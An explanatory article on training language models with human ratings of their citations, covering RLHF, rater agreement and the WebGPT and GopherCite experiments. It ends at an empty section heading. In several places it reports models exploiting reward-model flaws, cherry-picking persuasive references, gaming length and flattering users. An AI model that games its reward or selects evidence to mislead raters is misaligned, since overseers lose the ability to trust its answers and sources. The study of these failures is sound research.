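# Training language models on human judgements of their citations, and what raters can reliably judge about sources

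## Why models are trained to cite, and what raters are asked to judge

Large language models, which write text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next, answer most questions fluently whether or not the answer is right. Since about 2021, developers have trained some of these models to attach evidence to their answers, either a quotation or a link to a web page, and have used people's judgements of that evidence as the training signal. Two early systems of this kind were OpenAI's WebGPT, described in *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), and DeepMind's GopherCite, described in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022).

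The people who judge the answers are called raters, labelers, annotators or evaluators. Most are contractors. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that OpenAI has thousands of contractors helping to improve its models, and that several were fired for handing the work to an AI. The value of a rater's judgement depends on what the rater can know. A rater who has a claim and a quotation side by side can usually tell by reading them whether the quotation supports the claim, but often has no practical way to find out whether the claim is true.

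### Comparing answers without evidence

The most common form of human feedback is the preference comparison: a rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. When both answers are confident and factual, the rater may have little to go on except the prose. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) measured how well people judge such pairs. They had a model write two answers, several sentences long, to each of 100 factual prompts, then planted one to three errors (a wrong name, number or date) in one answer of each pair without changing the style. Three non-expert raters judged every pair. They declared a tie 18% of the time. When they did choose, they picked the answer without the planted errors 76.83% of the time, which is well above chance. Across all judgements, including ties, about 63%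 favoured the more accurate answer and about 19% favoured the one with the planted errors. Findeis and colleagues suggest that a rater who misses the one false statement among many may fall back on the quality of the writing.

An assertive style can also lead raters to miss factual errors. Using 2023 models, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked one group of crowdworkers to score answers for overall quality and another to mark specific errors in the same answers. Refusing to answer lowered the overall score most, while factual errors lowered it much less. The researchers then used hidden instructions to make the models write either cautiously or assertively, and carefully checked a subset of the answers themselves. The crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive answers. Overall quality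 scores also rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68), but this may be because better answers sound more assertive.

Experts would catch more, but companies do not always match raters to questions. In December 2024, Android Authority relayed a TechCrunch report about contractors who rated Google's Gemini. The contracting firm GlobalLogic had previously told them to skip prompts that needed expertise they lacked, but was now telling them to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand". Google says raters' scores "do not directly impact our algorithms or models", according to a Guardian report reproduced in casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*. The change is therefore stronger evidence about the work raters do than about how Gemini learns.

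### How comparisons become a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, turns comparisons into training. It normally starts from a model that has already learned to answer questions by imitating good examples. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey written for statisticians, describe the standard procedure, which runs roughly as follows:

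1. The model writes two or more answers to each of many questions.
2. Raters compare the answers in pairs and record which they prefer.
3. The developer fits a reward model, a second model that reads a question and an answer and returns a single number, so that the numbers predict the raters' choices.
4. The developer adjusts the answer-writing model so that its answers earn higher numbers.

The survey gives a real example in which two models were asked, "Do you know who the South African president is?" One replied "Jacob Zuma". The rater preferred the other reply, which named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking the latest sources. The recorded label is the same whether the rater knew the answer, liked the fuller reply or liked the note of caution.

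Fitting the reward model requires an assumption about how scores relate to choices. The usual one, the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, is

P(rater prefers A to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

and r(A) is the reward model's score for answer A. Equal scores give 50%. A one-point gap means that raters should prefer the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time, a two-point gap about 88%. The developer looks for the reward model that makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. Only differences enter the formula, so adding ten points to every score would change no prediction. A score on its own, in other words, has no fixed level at which an answer counts as acceptable, let alone true.

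In the fourth step, the developer trains the model to maximise its average score minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The reward model is imperfect, so without the penalty the model would learn to write answers that score well without being any better. An alternative, best-of-n, saves the compute of further training by drawing n answers from the existing model and keeping the one with the highest score.

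Truth affects this process only through the raters' choices. Suppose raters prefer a confident false answer to a hesitant true one 60% of the time. The best-fitting reward model then scores the false answer about 0.41 points higher (the natural logarithm of 60/40), and the fourth step pushes the language model towards answers like it. More comparisons from the same kind of rater would estimate that gap more precisely but would not remove it.

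Some choices may carry little information. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose between AI answers and explain each choice. On four trials per person, the answer they had rejected was secretly presented as the one they had chosen, and participants missed 91% of these swaps. One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is "the morning star" that referred to the planet Venus. Shown the rival answer, which called Lucifer himself a planet, the same person praised it as specific and accurate. Missing a swap does not prove the first choice worthless, since people can have a good reason for preferring one of two unfamiliar passages and then forget which one they preferred. But the reasons they give afterwards are poor evidence that they had a good one. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) raises a related doubt about ratings of exchanges as slight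 as "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you?", for which it could identify no preference that would make anyone rate the reply higher or lower.

Bad labels are also hard to notice once they are in the data. When Wu randomly flipped a tenth of the labels in a public set of comparisons, reward models trained on the altered data lost only 0.9 percentage points of accuracy at predicting choices.

Raters seem to have only a modest preference for answers that agree with the user. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large sets of human comparisons for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users when they are wrong. In the set with the strongest tilt towards agreement, the preferred answer agreed with the user more than its rival did in 35.5% of pairs and less in 24.9%; in the set with the weakest tilt, the two shares were almost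 equal. The tilt was often largest where the user was right. Most sycophancy also seems to begin before preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models after each stage of training. Just before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were just after it, and at least 85% of the finished models' scores. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons. Both results concern flattery, but citations are meant to help with a different problem, which is that even a rater with no wish to be flattered cannot see that a date is wrong.

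### Four questions about a citation

The proposed remedy is to require the model to show a passage from a source, so that the rater judges whether the passage supports the claim instead of researching the claim from scratch. Nakano and colleagues argue that this makes the feedback more accurate and less noisy. Claims can be technical, subjective or vague, but a developer can write a fairly unambiguous procedure for checking a claim against a set of sources.

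The procedure still leaves four easily confused questions: whether the quote is real, whether it supports the claim, whether the source is reliable, and whether the claim is true. An invented example shows how they differ. Someone asks when the lighthouse in the town of Harnsworth changed from oil to electric light. The keeper's logbook, which is not online, gives 1934. The table lists five answers a model might give.

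| Answer | Evidence shown | Quote real? | Supports the claim? | Source reliable? | Claim true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1931 | "The lamp went electric in 1931", a sentence the model made up and credited to a county history | No | Yes, as worded | Yes | No |
| 1931 | "Mains electricity reached Harnsworth in 1931", from the county history | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 1934 | The same sentence about mains electricity | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
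| 1934 | "The lamp went electric in 1934", from a holiday-cottage advertisement | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 1931 | "The lamp went electric in 1931", a misprint in the county history | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Software can check whether a quote is real by searching the page for the words, and GopherCite's software prevents the model from producing a quotation that is not in the source. A person has to read the quote to judge whether it supports the claim. A hurried rater could easily accept the sentence about mains electricity as support, since it is about the right town and period. Judging whether the source is reliable requires knowledge of the publisher, which the quoted passage does not supply, and the rater would need the logbook to check whether the claim is true.

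In this vocabulary, a claim is supported if the cited text is enough to establish it, whether or not the claim is true. Some projects define support differently. WebGPT's raters scored the trustworthiness of sources in a separate step, but their instructions also defined a supported claim as one that is backed by a reliable reference or is common knowledge. The label "supported" therefore depended partly on reliability too.

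A reward for support alone would rank the last answer in the table, which gives a false date, above the third, which gives a true one. There is some reason to mark the third answer down, since a reader could not have checked it from the evidence given. The last answer is the more serious problem, because nothing the rater sees would reveal the error. How often such cases arise depends partly on how often decent sources are wrong, and also on who picks the evidence, which here is the model. Menick and colleagues point out that a single study can look convincing to someone unaware that several others failed to replicate it. Nakano and colleagues concede that their procedure encourages a model to cherry-pick references that raters will find persuasive.

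### Measuring agreement between raters

If judging support is a matter of reading, two raters given the same passage should usually give the same label. The agreement rate is the share of items on which they do. It can also measure how often one person gives the same answer twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared the same pairs of answers again after three days, with their first choices hidden, and preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 cases. They were judging overall preference, so changes in taste could explain some of the changed choices.

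The agreement rate is misleading when one label is much commoner than the other. Two people who marked every citation "supported" without reading a word would agree perfectly. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement to be expected if each rater kept to their usual mix of labels but applied them without regard to the item:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

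Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. Suppose two raters label 100 citations. Both say "supported" on 70 and both say "not supported" on 10, and the other 20 split evenly:

| | Rater 2: supported | Rater 2: not supported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: supported | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Rater 1: not supported | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The agreement rate is 80%. Each rater says "supported" 80% of the time, so by chance both would say it on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of items and both would say "not supported" on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, which makes 68% in all. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375, which is much less reassuring than 80%. The table shows that both raters rejected only 10 of the 30 citations that at least one of them rejected, and those 30 are the ones that matter to a developer who wants to catch bad citations.

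Percentage agreement and kappa give similar results when the labels are evenly mixed. Two annotators in *PairPref* (2026), a study of when a model should use what it remembers about a user, judged whether a stored preference applied in each of 400 situations. They agreed on 99.25%, with a kappa of 0.985. On a second question, both gave all 400 items the same label, so agreement was 100%. Kappa was undefined because chance agreement was also 100%, which makes the formula divide zero by zero. Findeis and colleagues prefer the plain agreement rate because it is easier to interpret, with guessing at about 50%, and that is reasonable for a choice between two answers. With support labels, chance agreement depends on the share of citations that pass, so an agreement rate means little without that share. Neither measure shows whether a cited claim is true, since two careful readers would both mark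 the misprinted lighthouse date as supported.

Evidence on how well raters do these tasks comes from experiments that train models on raters' judgements, studies in which several people label the same citations, and controlled experiments in which the researchers know which claims are false but the participants do not. Votes on AI search products and audits of them add evidence from everyday use, where people are free to ignore the sources.

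## The WebGPT experiment: comparing answers by their references

WebGPT was the first large test of training a model on people's judgements of answers together with their sources. OpenAI built it in 2021 by giving GPT-3, its main language model at the time, a simple web browser. Nearly all the questions came from ELI5, a dataset of posts from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", where people ask for plain explanations of almost anything. A good answer takes a paragraph or more and makes several claims, any of which could be wrong.

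### How the model finds its evidence

WebGPT browses entirely through text. At each step the model receives a new summary containing the question, its past actions and the part of the web page now in view, and it replies with one command. It can send a query to Microsoft's Bing search engine, follow a link, scroll, go back, look for a phrase on the page or quote a passage. The summary is the model's only record of what it has read.

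To quote a passage, the model writes out the words, or only the beginning and end of a long extract. The software looks for them on the current page, ignoring capitalization and spacing, and saves the extract only if it finds them. WebGPT's references are therefore real passages from real pages, so raters can concentrate on what the passages establish. To keep the model from copying an existing reply, the software also removes links to Reddit and Quora and blocks any page that shares a run of ten words with the question.

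The model browses until it issues a stop command or reaches a limit on the number of actions or the total length of its quotes. If it has saved at least one quote, it then receives the question and the quotes and writes an answer, citing by number the quotes it relies on.

Nakano and colleagues include an answer to the question of why people decided that certain words were "bad". Its opening remark, that we have all learned not to use some words in public, has no citation. The answer then explains that there is no single reason, since each word has its own history and means different things in different cultures and families, and cites an extract from Vermont Public Radio that makes the same point in much the same words. A rater can accept the opening remark as common knowledge and check the explanation by comparing two short passages, without knowing any linguistics. But the rater cannot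 tell from the extract whether other researchers would disagree with the cognitive scientist whom the station interviewed.

GPT-3 could not use the browser's commands without training. Contractors therefore answered about 6,200 questions through a point-and-click version of the browser, spending about 15 minutes on each, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate their actions. The resulting model could write answers with references, but imitation alone is unlikely to take a model far beyond the people it imitates, so OpenAI collected comparisons of answers to improve it further.

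### The comparison procedure

For each comparison, a rater saw one question and two answers, each with its own references. The instructions set out seven steps:

1. Read the question, and flag it if it makes no sense or should not be answered.
2. Read the first answer along with the passages it quotes.
3. Rate how far the sources behind it can be trusted.
4. Mark each claim in the answer with its level of support and its relevance to the question.
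5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the second answer.
6. Compare the two answers on unsupported and irrelevant information, on the usefulness of the information at each level of support, and on coherence.
7. Weigh everything up and give a final rating for overall usefulness.

The ratings in steps 6 and 7 used a five-point scale that ran from "A much better" through "Equally good" to "B much better".

The instructions did not require raters to do their own research, which Nakano and colleagues thought would be difficult and subjective. A claim counted as supported if it had a reliable reference or was common knowledge, so raters would accept a false claim from a source they trusted and reject a true claim without a reference unless they considered it common knowledge. Raters with different educations will disagree about what is common knowledge.

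For the final rating, OpenAI asked raters to use their best judgement but gave them a rough order of priority. Unsupported information came first, then whether the answer dealt with the core question. Additional helpful information came next, then coherence and citation errors, and irrelevant information usually came last. A rater could still prefer a helpful answer with one unsupported claim to a dull one with none, because raters were judging usefulness "all things considered".

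For most of the project, OpenAI required raters to complete every step of the procedure on 10% of comparisons and only the final rating on the rest. Towards the end, it also required the ratings for unsupported information and coherence on every comparison, and it dropped the flags on questions because raters were overusing them. Some final ratings therefore followed a claim-by-claim check, but others may have followed an ordinary reading, and the final rating alone is not enough to tell which.

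### The raters and how far they agreed

OpenAI collected about 21,500 comparisons, which took about 10 minutes each on average, or roughly 3,600 hours in total. Ten contractors from the freelancing site Upwork supplied about a quarter of the project's data, including both demonstrations and comparisons, and 46 from the data company Surge AI supplied the rest. Most had at least an undergraduate degree. OpenAI gave each contractor a paid trial of a few hours, checked their work by hand, and paid by the hour so that they had no reason to rush.

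Five of the 56 contractors produced about half the data, so their views on what makes a website trustworthy, or on how much an unsupported sentence should count against a good explanation, had about as much weight as those of the other 51 combined. A small group of practised raters is probably more consistent than a large crowd, but a reward model trained on this data could not easily separate any habit they shared from a general human preference.

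To measure consistency, the researchers completed about 100 comparisons themselves and gave the same ones to every rater. Raters agreed with one another 73% of the time and with the researchers 74% of the time. In these figures, a match counts as one, opposite preferences count as zero, and a preference for one answer against a rating of "Equally good" counts as half.

Some of the 73% agreement would occur by chance. Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, reanalysed ratings that the WebGPT team shared with them. About 26% of the 17,598 comparisons between two model answers were ties. If ties were equally common in the shared tasks, and raters otherwise chose A and B equally often, two people rating without looking at the answers would agree about 53% of the time under this scoring. Correcting for that gives a kappa of about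 0.42. Raters clearly agreed more often than chance would produce, but a single rating was a noisy measurement, and nearly all the comparisons had only one rater.

Nakano and colleagues argue that references improve agreement, but they did not report a matched test in which raters judged the same answers with the references hidden. Xu and colleagues offer a rough comparison. They hired 13 experts in fields such as biology, law and history to compare answers in their own field, and supplied no sources. In the fields with more than one expert, two experts picked the same answer about 80% of the time. However, the experts could not declare a tie, they spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question, and some of their pairs consisted of two human answers, on which they agreed more often. Their higher figure therefore does not show that references are useless, but it does show that WebGPT's 73% agreement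 rate is not, on its own, evidence that references help. The 73% also measures agreement on overall usefulness, so raters who agree about every citation may still prefer different answers as a matter of taste.

### What the final rating leaves out

OpenAI trained the reward model on about 16,000 of the comparisons and kept the rest for evaluation. The model scored each answer together with its references, and for ties it was trained to predict that each answer had a 50% chance of being preferred. OpenAI merged "much better" with "better", which reduced ten minutes of a rater's work to A, B or a tie. It did not use the trustworthiness ratings, the claim-by-claim marks or the comparison of unsupported information in training.

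Suppose answer A makes six claims, one of them unsupported, and answer B makes three, all supported. A rater who has marked every claim correctly may still prefer A because it explains more. The reward model is trained only on that preference, so A's score rises as a whole, with the unsupported claim credited along with the other five. If the rater prefers B, the preference doesn't directly show which claim in A was at fault. Over thousands of comparisons, a capable reward model could still learn that unsupported claims tend to lower ratings, but only from preferences that also depend on completeness, clarity and taste.

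In OpenAI's own data, raters often preferred one answer overall even when they rated the two equal on support. When they compared WebGPT's answers with answers that contractors had written using the same browser, they could also rate which was better on factuality, which in the instructions meant whether the references backed the answer. Xu and colleagues count 590 such ratings, of which only 149 favoured one side. The overall ratings for the same set of 761 comparisons favoured one side 637 times. Even if all 171 comparisons without a factuality rating had an overall winner, raters must have picked a winner in at least 317 comparisons where they had rated the two answers equal on factuality. The human answers won 52% of the decided ratings on factuality, 61% on overall usefulness and 70% on coherence. (The set pools three versions of WebGPT, so these shares differ from the result for the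 best version below.) Most of the factuality ties may mean that both answers were well supported, but they could also mean that raters missed differences in support, and we can't tell which from the ratings.

OpenAI tried to use some of the discarded detail by training the reward model to predict some of the other ratings and annotations alongside the final rating, but this did not significantly improve accuracy. The result is only weak evidence that the detail is worthless, because raters could skip most of it on nine comparisons out of ten, which left less of it to learn from. The test also measured how well the reward model predicted final ratings, so a model that had become better at detecting unsupported claims would improve little on it if those claims rarely determined the final rating.

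Xu and colleagues later trained a small reward model on the comparisons that OpenAI released, to predict which answer raters preferred. On pairs of model answers, it was right 59% of the time when given only the question and the answers, and 61% when also given the reference documents. On pairs of human and model answers, adding the documents lowered its accuracy from 62% to 60%. The reward model had about 150 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), compared with 175 billion in the largest WebGPT model, and may have been too weak to compare a claim with a passage.

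Length was easier to learn. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on the released comparisons. It predicted raters' choices 61.5% of the time, while always picking the longer answer would have been right 55.7% of the time. When they balanced the data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely above guessing. Balancing also discarded data, which may explain part of the fall. Adding artificial pairs to the data instead roughly halved the link between length and score, and accuracy still reached 62.5%, so the ratings do reflect something besides length.

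Singhal and colleagues then used their original reward model to train a language model that did not browse. Training lengthened its average answer from 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 230. When the researchers compared answers of similar length, only 2% of the gain in reward remained. A language model used as a judge rated the trained model's answers better than the untrained model's 58% of the time. Training with a formula that rewarded only length, with no human ratings, did almost as well, at 56%.

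Some preference for length is reasonable. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that people tend to rate a thorough explanation with evidence above a short, vague one. OpenAI's largest reward model was also 25 times the size of the one Singhal and colleagues trained, and it was given the references, so it may have learned much more from the same ratings. But a developer who keeps only an overall verdict cannot easily tell whether the reward model rewards evidence or just the extra length that evidence brings.

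### How well the trained model did

OpenAI used the reward model in two ways. In best-of-64, the imitation-trained model researched and answered each question 64 times, and OpenAI kept the answer with the highest score. Raters preferred this answer to a single answer from the imitation-trained model 68% of the time. When OpenAI instead trained the model by reinforcement learning against the same reward model, raters preferred its answers to the imitation-trained model's 58% of the time. Combining the two methods brought little benefit over best-of-64 alone.

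Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap. Sixty-four attempts can cover many more websites than one, and the reward model scores the results after all the attempts are finished. Reinforcement learning also needs careful tuning and may be more likely to produce answers that exploit flaws in the reward model. Much of the benefit of human feedback in WebGPT came from choosing among answers that the model could already write.

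Two tests compared the best version, which had 175 billion parameters and used best-of-64, with people. In the first, raters compared its answers with those of the contractors who had demonstrated the browser, and preferred the model's 56% of the time, counting ties as half. The raters saw both sets of references and followed the same procedure as in training. Since the model had learned to browse by imitating these contractors, a result above 50% suggests that the feedback taught it something more. However, a model could also score above 50% by making fewer careless mistakes than the people it imitated.

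The test used the same criteria the reward model had learned to predict, so the 56% shows that WebGPT got better at satisfying them, but not that its answers were true more often than the contractors'. OpenAI's announcement of the system described the two sets of answers as similar in factual accuracy, which raters had judged by looking at references.

The other test compared WebGPT's answers with the highest-voted Reddit answer to each question, and raters preferred WebGPT's 69% of the time. Reddit answers rarely have citations, so OpenAI removed the citations and references from WebGPT's answers. It also hired new contractors who had never seen the detailed instructions and gave them a short set instead. OpenAI asked them which answer was more accurate, easier to follow and more helpful overall. It told them to check claims with a search engine unless the answer was obvious to them, and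 warned that some information might be subtly wrong or fabricated. The raters therefore had to judge accuracy without the evidence WebGPT had collected.

Nakano and colleagues consider the 69% less meaningful than the 56%. They argue that checking facts without references often takes expertise, even with a search engine, and that short instructions leave it unclear what raters were rewarding. Raters could probably also tell from the writing style which answer came from Reddit. Some Reddit answers contained links that raters were told not to open, which may have counted against those answers.

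Later comparisons are another reason to be cautious about the 69% figure. The experts hired by Xu and colleagues preferred answers from a version of GPT-3 without a browser to highly upvoted Reddit answers 61.8% of the time. In *Localizing and Mitigating Errors in Long-form Question Answering* (2024), experts preferred GPT-4's answers to human ones 80.7% of the time, which the researchers attributed partly to a liking for fluent prose. These percentages are not directly comparable with OpenAI's because the questions and judges differed. Still, a model could beat popular Reddit answers without WebGPT's browser or training, and some of the 69% may reflect good writing.

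### The case for references and its limits

Nakano and colleagues had the model collect references not only to make feedback more accurate and less noisy, but also to let people inspect how it arrived at an answer. This helps users as well as raters, since a reader who doubts a claim can check its source. In its developer guide *Citation Formatting*, OpenAI still recommends citations as a way to help readers verify responses.

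The comments raters left with their verdicts show what references allowed them to check. One rater criticised an answer for calling pi bonds, a type of chemical bond, the weakest, "which its sources don't state, only calling them weaker than sigma bonds". The rater could spot this mismatch without knowing any chemistry. In the study by Xu and colleagues, an expert rejected an answer about blood clots because blood thinners cannot break clots down, though no quotation had prompted the objection. A WebGPT rater would have caught that error only if the quoted passages contradicted the claim or failed to support it.

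Xu and colleagues compared 50 comments from experts with 50 from WebGPT's raters. Experts mentioned factuality in 36 comments and WebGPT's raters in 20. Experts also gave completeness as a deciding reason in 12 comments, compared with 6 for WebGPT's raters, who more often cited conciseness or specific detail. Part of the difference comes from the study's design, because the experts' form asked directly about factual errors and their comments were more than three times as long. But the difference in completeness is to be expected, since a rater who has only the quoted passages cannot easily know what they omit.

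References also did not make errors easy to see. Nakano and colleagues believe that WebGPT invents fewer facts than GPT-3 on ELI5 questions, but they did not test this directly because raters had trouble spotting subtle hallucinations, which are false statements that look plausible. They base this belief on earlier research, which found that giving models retrieved text reduces hallucination, and on the ratings that put WebGPT level with human demonstrators. They also report that WebGPT's falsehoods are typically mistakes in paraphrasing or combining information rather than wild inventions. A careful reader could in principle catch such a mistake by comparing the answer with its source, but the wording is likely to be close enough that a quick check would miss it.

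Even perfect checking of this kind would leave the choice of evidence to the model. Suppose the model researches a folk remedy 64 times. In 60 attempts it finds the trials in which the remedy failed and writes a hedged answer. In the other four it finds a single favourable trial and quotes only that. One of those four answers could well score highest, because it makes a clear and useful claim that its reference fully supports. Best-of-64 would then discard the 60 better-informed answers, and a rater who marked the winning claim as supported would be following the instructions correctly. The reward model receives the quotes that accompany an answer, but not the pages that the model read and left out.

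OpenAI saw early signs of this kind of selection in WebGPT, which tended to accept whatever a question assumed. OpenAI expected the problem to get worse with more capable models and more contested questions, and warned in its announcement that citing sources would eventually "not be enough to evaluate factual accuracy". It proposed debate, in which models learn to find evidence both for and against a claim, so that raters would not depend on quotations from one side.

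## The GopherCite experiment: asking whether a verbatim quote supports the answer

WebGPT's raters could mark each claim as supported or unsupported, but OpenAI trained its reward model only on their overall verdicts. GopherCite, which DeepMind published in March 2022, used judgements of support in training. It also simplified the raters' job. Each answer came with one quotation, which software ensured was real, and the rater decided whether it was enough to establish the answer.

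In *GopherCite*, an announcement for general readers, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) compare the system with Gopher, the 280-billion-parameter language model on which DeepMind built it. When they asked how many times Lake Placid had hosted the Winter Olympics, Gopher listed 1932, 1980 and, incorrectly, 1936. GopherCite answered "two" and quoted a Wikipedia passage that gives the years 1932 and 1980, so a rater can check the answer by counting the years in the quote.

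### How software keeps the quotes verbatim

GopherCite's software sends the question unchanged to Google Search, takes up to ten of the resulting pages and cuts long ones down to the text around the search engine's snippet. The model, which does not browse, then writes candidate answers from one page at a time, and the reward model picks the one to show.

Each candidate is a single string of text containing a claim, a page title and a quote, in that order. A percent sign and a bracket open and close each part, with a different type of bracket for each, so that software can detect which part the model is writing. The model may write anything in the claim, but in the quote the software blocks any word or piece of a word that would not continue a passage from the retrieved pages, so the model can only keep copying, end the quote or start copying from another place. DeepMind's handwritten examples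 sometimes skip part of a passage and mark the gap with an ellipsis, so the software ensures that each fragment is copied exactly but not that the joined fragments keep the meaning of the original.

After a short round of training, the model produced perfect quotes only about 75% of the time without the software. *When Copying Is Hard* (2026) offers a new method for making models reproduce a passage exactly. Some developers avoid the problem by having software extract the cited text instead of having the model copy it. Anthropic's *Citations* documents a feature that works this way, which guarantees that every citation points to a real place in the supplied documents.

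The order of the slots also matters. The model writes the claim before it picks the quote, so the probability of a complete response is

P(claim, quote | question, pages) = P(claim | question, pages) × P(quote | claim, question, pages)

The model writes its answer first and then finds a passage to go with it. Menick and colleagues do not try to guarantee that the quote is the reason for the answer. In *16 - Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, a podcast interview with one of GopherCite's senior researchers, Filan (2022) worried that the training objective amounts to making up convincing evidence. Irving replied that one quote was never meant to be enough, and that DeepMind planned to let models answer each other with further quotes. Finding out where an answer came from would be a task for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

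### The training loop

Instead of paying people for demonstrations, as OpenAI had, DeepMind had Gopher produce its own examples:

1. The researchers put a few worked examples in Gopher's prompt and had it write tens of thousands of answers with quotes.
2. Raters judged the answers, and DeepMind trained Gopher to imitate about 5,000 that they had found both plausible and supported.
3. DeepMind trained a reward model on raters' comparisons.
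4. It trained the language model against the reward model by reinforcement learning.
5. Raters judged answers from the improved model, and the cycle began again.

DeepMind ran this loop four times with short factual questions and twice more with questions from ELI5, the Reddit dataset that OpenAI also used.

The fourth step included what Menick and colleagues call a bad-syntax penalty. A program deducted two points from the reward if the output did not follow the three-slot format, named a page the model had not been given, misquoted the source (ignoring capitalization), left out the claim or the quote, or gave a very short quote. The software that restricted the model to real passages was a prototype and did not prevent every error, so DeepMind also trained the model to avoid these mistakes.

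### A reward model with two tasks

The reward model was a smaller language model with 7 billion parameters. It received the question, the claim and the quote, but not the rest of the page, because the raters did not see the rest of the page either. It had two things to predict: which of two answers raters preferred and, for each answer separately, whether they had marked it as both supported and plausible. DeepMind gave the two tasks equal weight:

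total loss = ½ × (preference loss + supported-and-plausible loss)

A loss is a measure of error that training tries to reduce. The preference loss is large when the reward model gives a low probability to the choice raters made. The other loss is large when the model gives a low probability to the raters' judgement of whether an answer is supported and plausible.

Suppose a rater compares answers A and B, neither of which has a quote that establishes it, and prefers A because it is better written. The preference loss only pushes A's score above B's, so the supported-and-plausible loss is needed to record that both answers failed. DeepMind ranked answers by the preference score, but the same network predicts both preference and the supported-and-plausible label, so what it learns about support can also affect the ranking. It does not learn whether an answer failed on support or plausibility,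 because a single yes-or-no label covers both.

DeepMind also instructed raters to prefer an answer that was both plausible and supported over one that was not. WebGPT's raters had no such rule.

The training data contained 33,242 comparisons. More than half, 17,954, used Natural Questions, a set of questions people had typed into Google. ELI5 supplied 5,338, and two other question sets together supplied 4,133. The researchers made the remaining 5,817, about one in six, from a public fact-checking dataset called FEVER, without using DeepMind's raters. FEVER's creators had altered Wikipedia sentences to produce claims and had people mark whether a passage supported or refuted each one.

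One FEVER claim is that Roman Atwood is a content creator. DeepMind had Gopher turn it into the question "Who is Roman Atwood?" and paired an answer that repeated the claim with one that denied it, giving both the same quote. The answer that repeated the claim was labelled preferred, supported and plausible if FEVER's annotators had marked the claim as supported, and the denial got those labels if they had marked it as refuted. Since the quote is the same on both sides, the reward model has to compare it with each answer to predict the label. Other pairs used the same answer twice, once with the real quote and once with a quote assembled from random sentences, so that only the quote could explain the preference. When the researchers rated 50 of these artificial comparisons, they agreed with the automatic label 87% of the time.

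### What raters saw and what they were told

Raters saw the question and two answers. Each answer had its claim in a blue box and its evidence in a grey box, with the page title above the quote. DeepMind left out the web address so that raters would judge the quote by itself. It warned them that the answers came from an untrustworthy model and might be false or "even deliberately lying to you". It also asked them to explain each choice in at least seven words.

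Raters first judged whether each answer was plausible, meaning a reasonable, on-topic reply, and whether the quote supported it. The two labels often came apart, as in these examples from Menick and colleagues:

| Question | GopherCite's answer | What the quote contains | Plausible? | Supported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where did the ancestors of the domestic goat originate? | Western Asia | Goats were adapted from the wild bezoar ibex in western Asia | Yes | Yes |
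| Which West Yorkshire town on the River Aire has a rugby league team? | Castleford | Castleford has a rugby league team, with no mention of the county or the river | Yes | No |
| Why do strawberries have their seeds on the outside? | Because they are the only fruit that does | Strawberries are the only fruit with seeds on the outside | No | Yes |

The Castleford answer is correct, and many British raters would know that. They marked it down because the quote covers only half of the question. The strawberry answer repeats its source accurately but explains nothing.

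When neither answer was clearly better on these two labels, raters could prefer the one that was more helpful, required less reading or used more natural English. They could also declare a tie.

DeepMind told raters to use only the information on the screen, not to search for anything, and to assume that Wikipedia is always correct. Judging support still required more than reading, because the quote had to be "sufficient to convince you that the whole answer is true", and a rater who knew that an answer was false had to mark it as unsupported.

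These rules can conflict. Suppose Wikipedia gave the wrong year for the electric light in the Harnsworth lighthouse, and GopherCite repeated the year and quoted the sentence. Most raters would mark the answer as supported, since the quote states it. If a rater from Harnsworth knew the real year, one rule would require them to mark the answer as unsupported, and another would require them to assume that Wikipedia was right. Raters can also use their own knowledge only to reject an answer, so a rater who knows that an answer is true must still reject it if the quote is not enough.

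Without the exception for known falsehoods, raters would be rewarding statements they knew to be wrong. But the exception makes the label depend on who happens to be rating, and majority voting removes most of the benefit. DeepMind collected several ratings of each answer and kept the majority verdict. If one rater in five knows that an answer is false, the chance that at least two out of three raters know it is only about 10%.

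The assumption about Wikipedia also fitted the system poorly, because the instructions described every quote as coming from Wikipedia while the best versions of GopherCite drew on the whole web. When asked where wild-caught sockeye salmon comes from, GopherCite answered that it came from waters off Alaska and quoted a page that began "Our sockeye salmon are 100% wild". Raters marked the answer plausible and supported. The page apparently belonged to a company selling Alaskan fish, which had no reason to mention that Canada and Russia also catch wild sockeye.

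### Choosing raters who agree with the researchers

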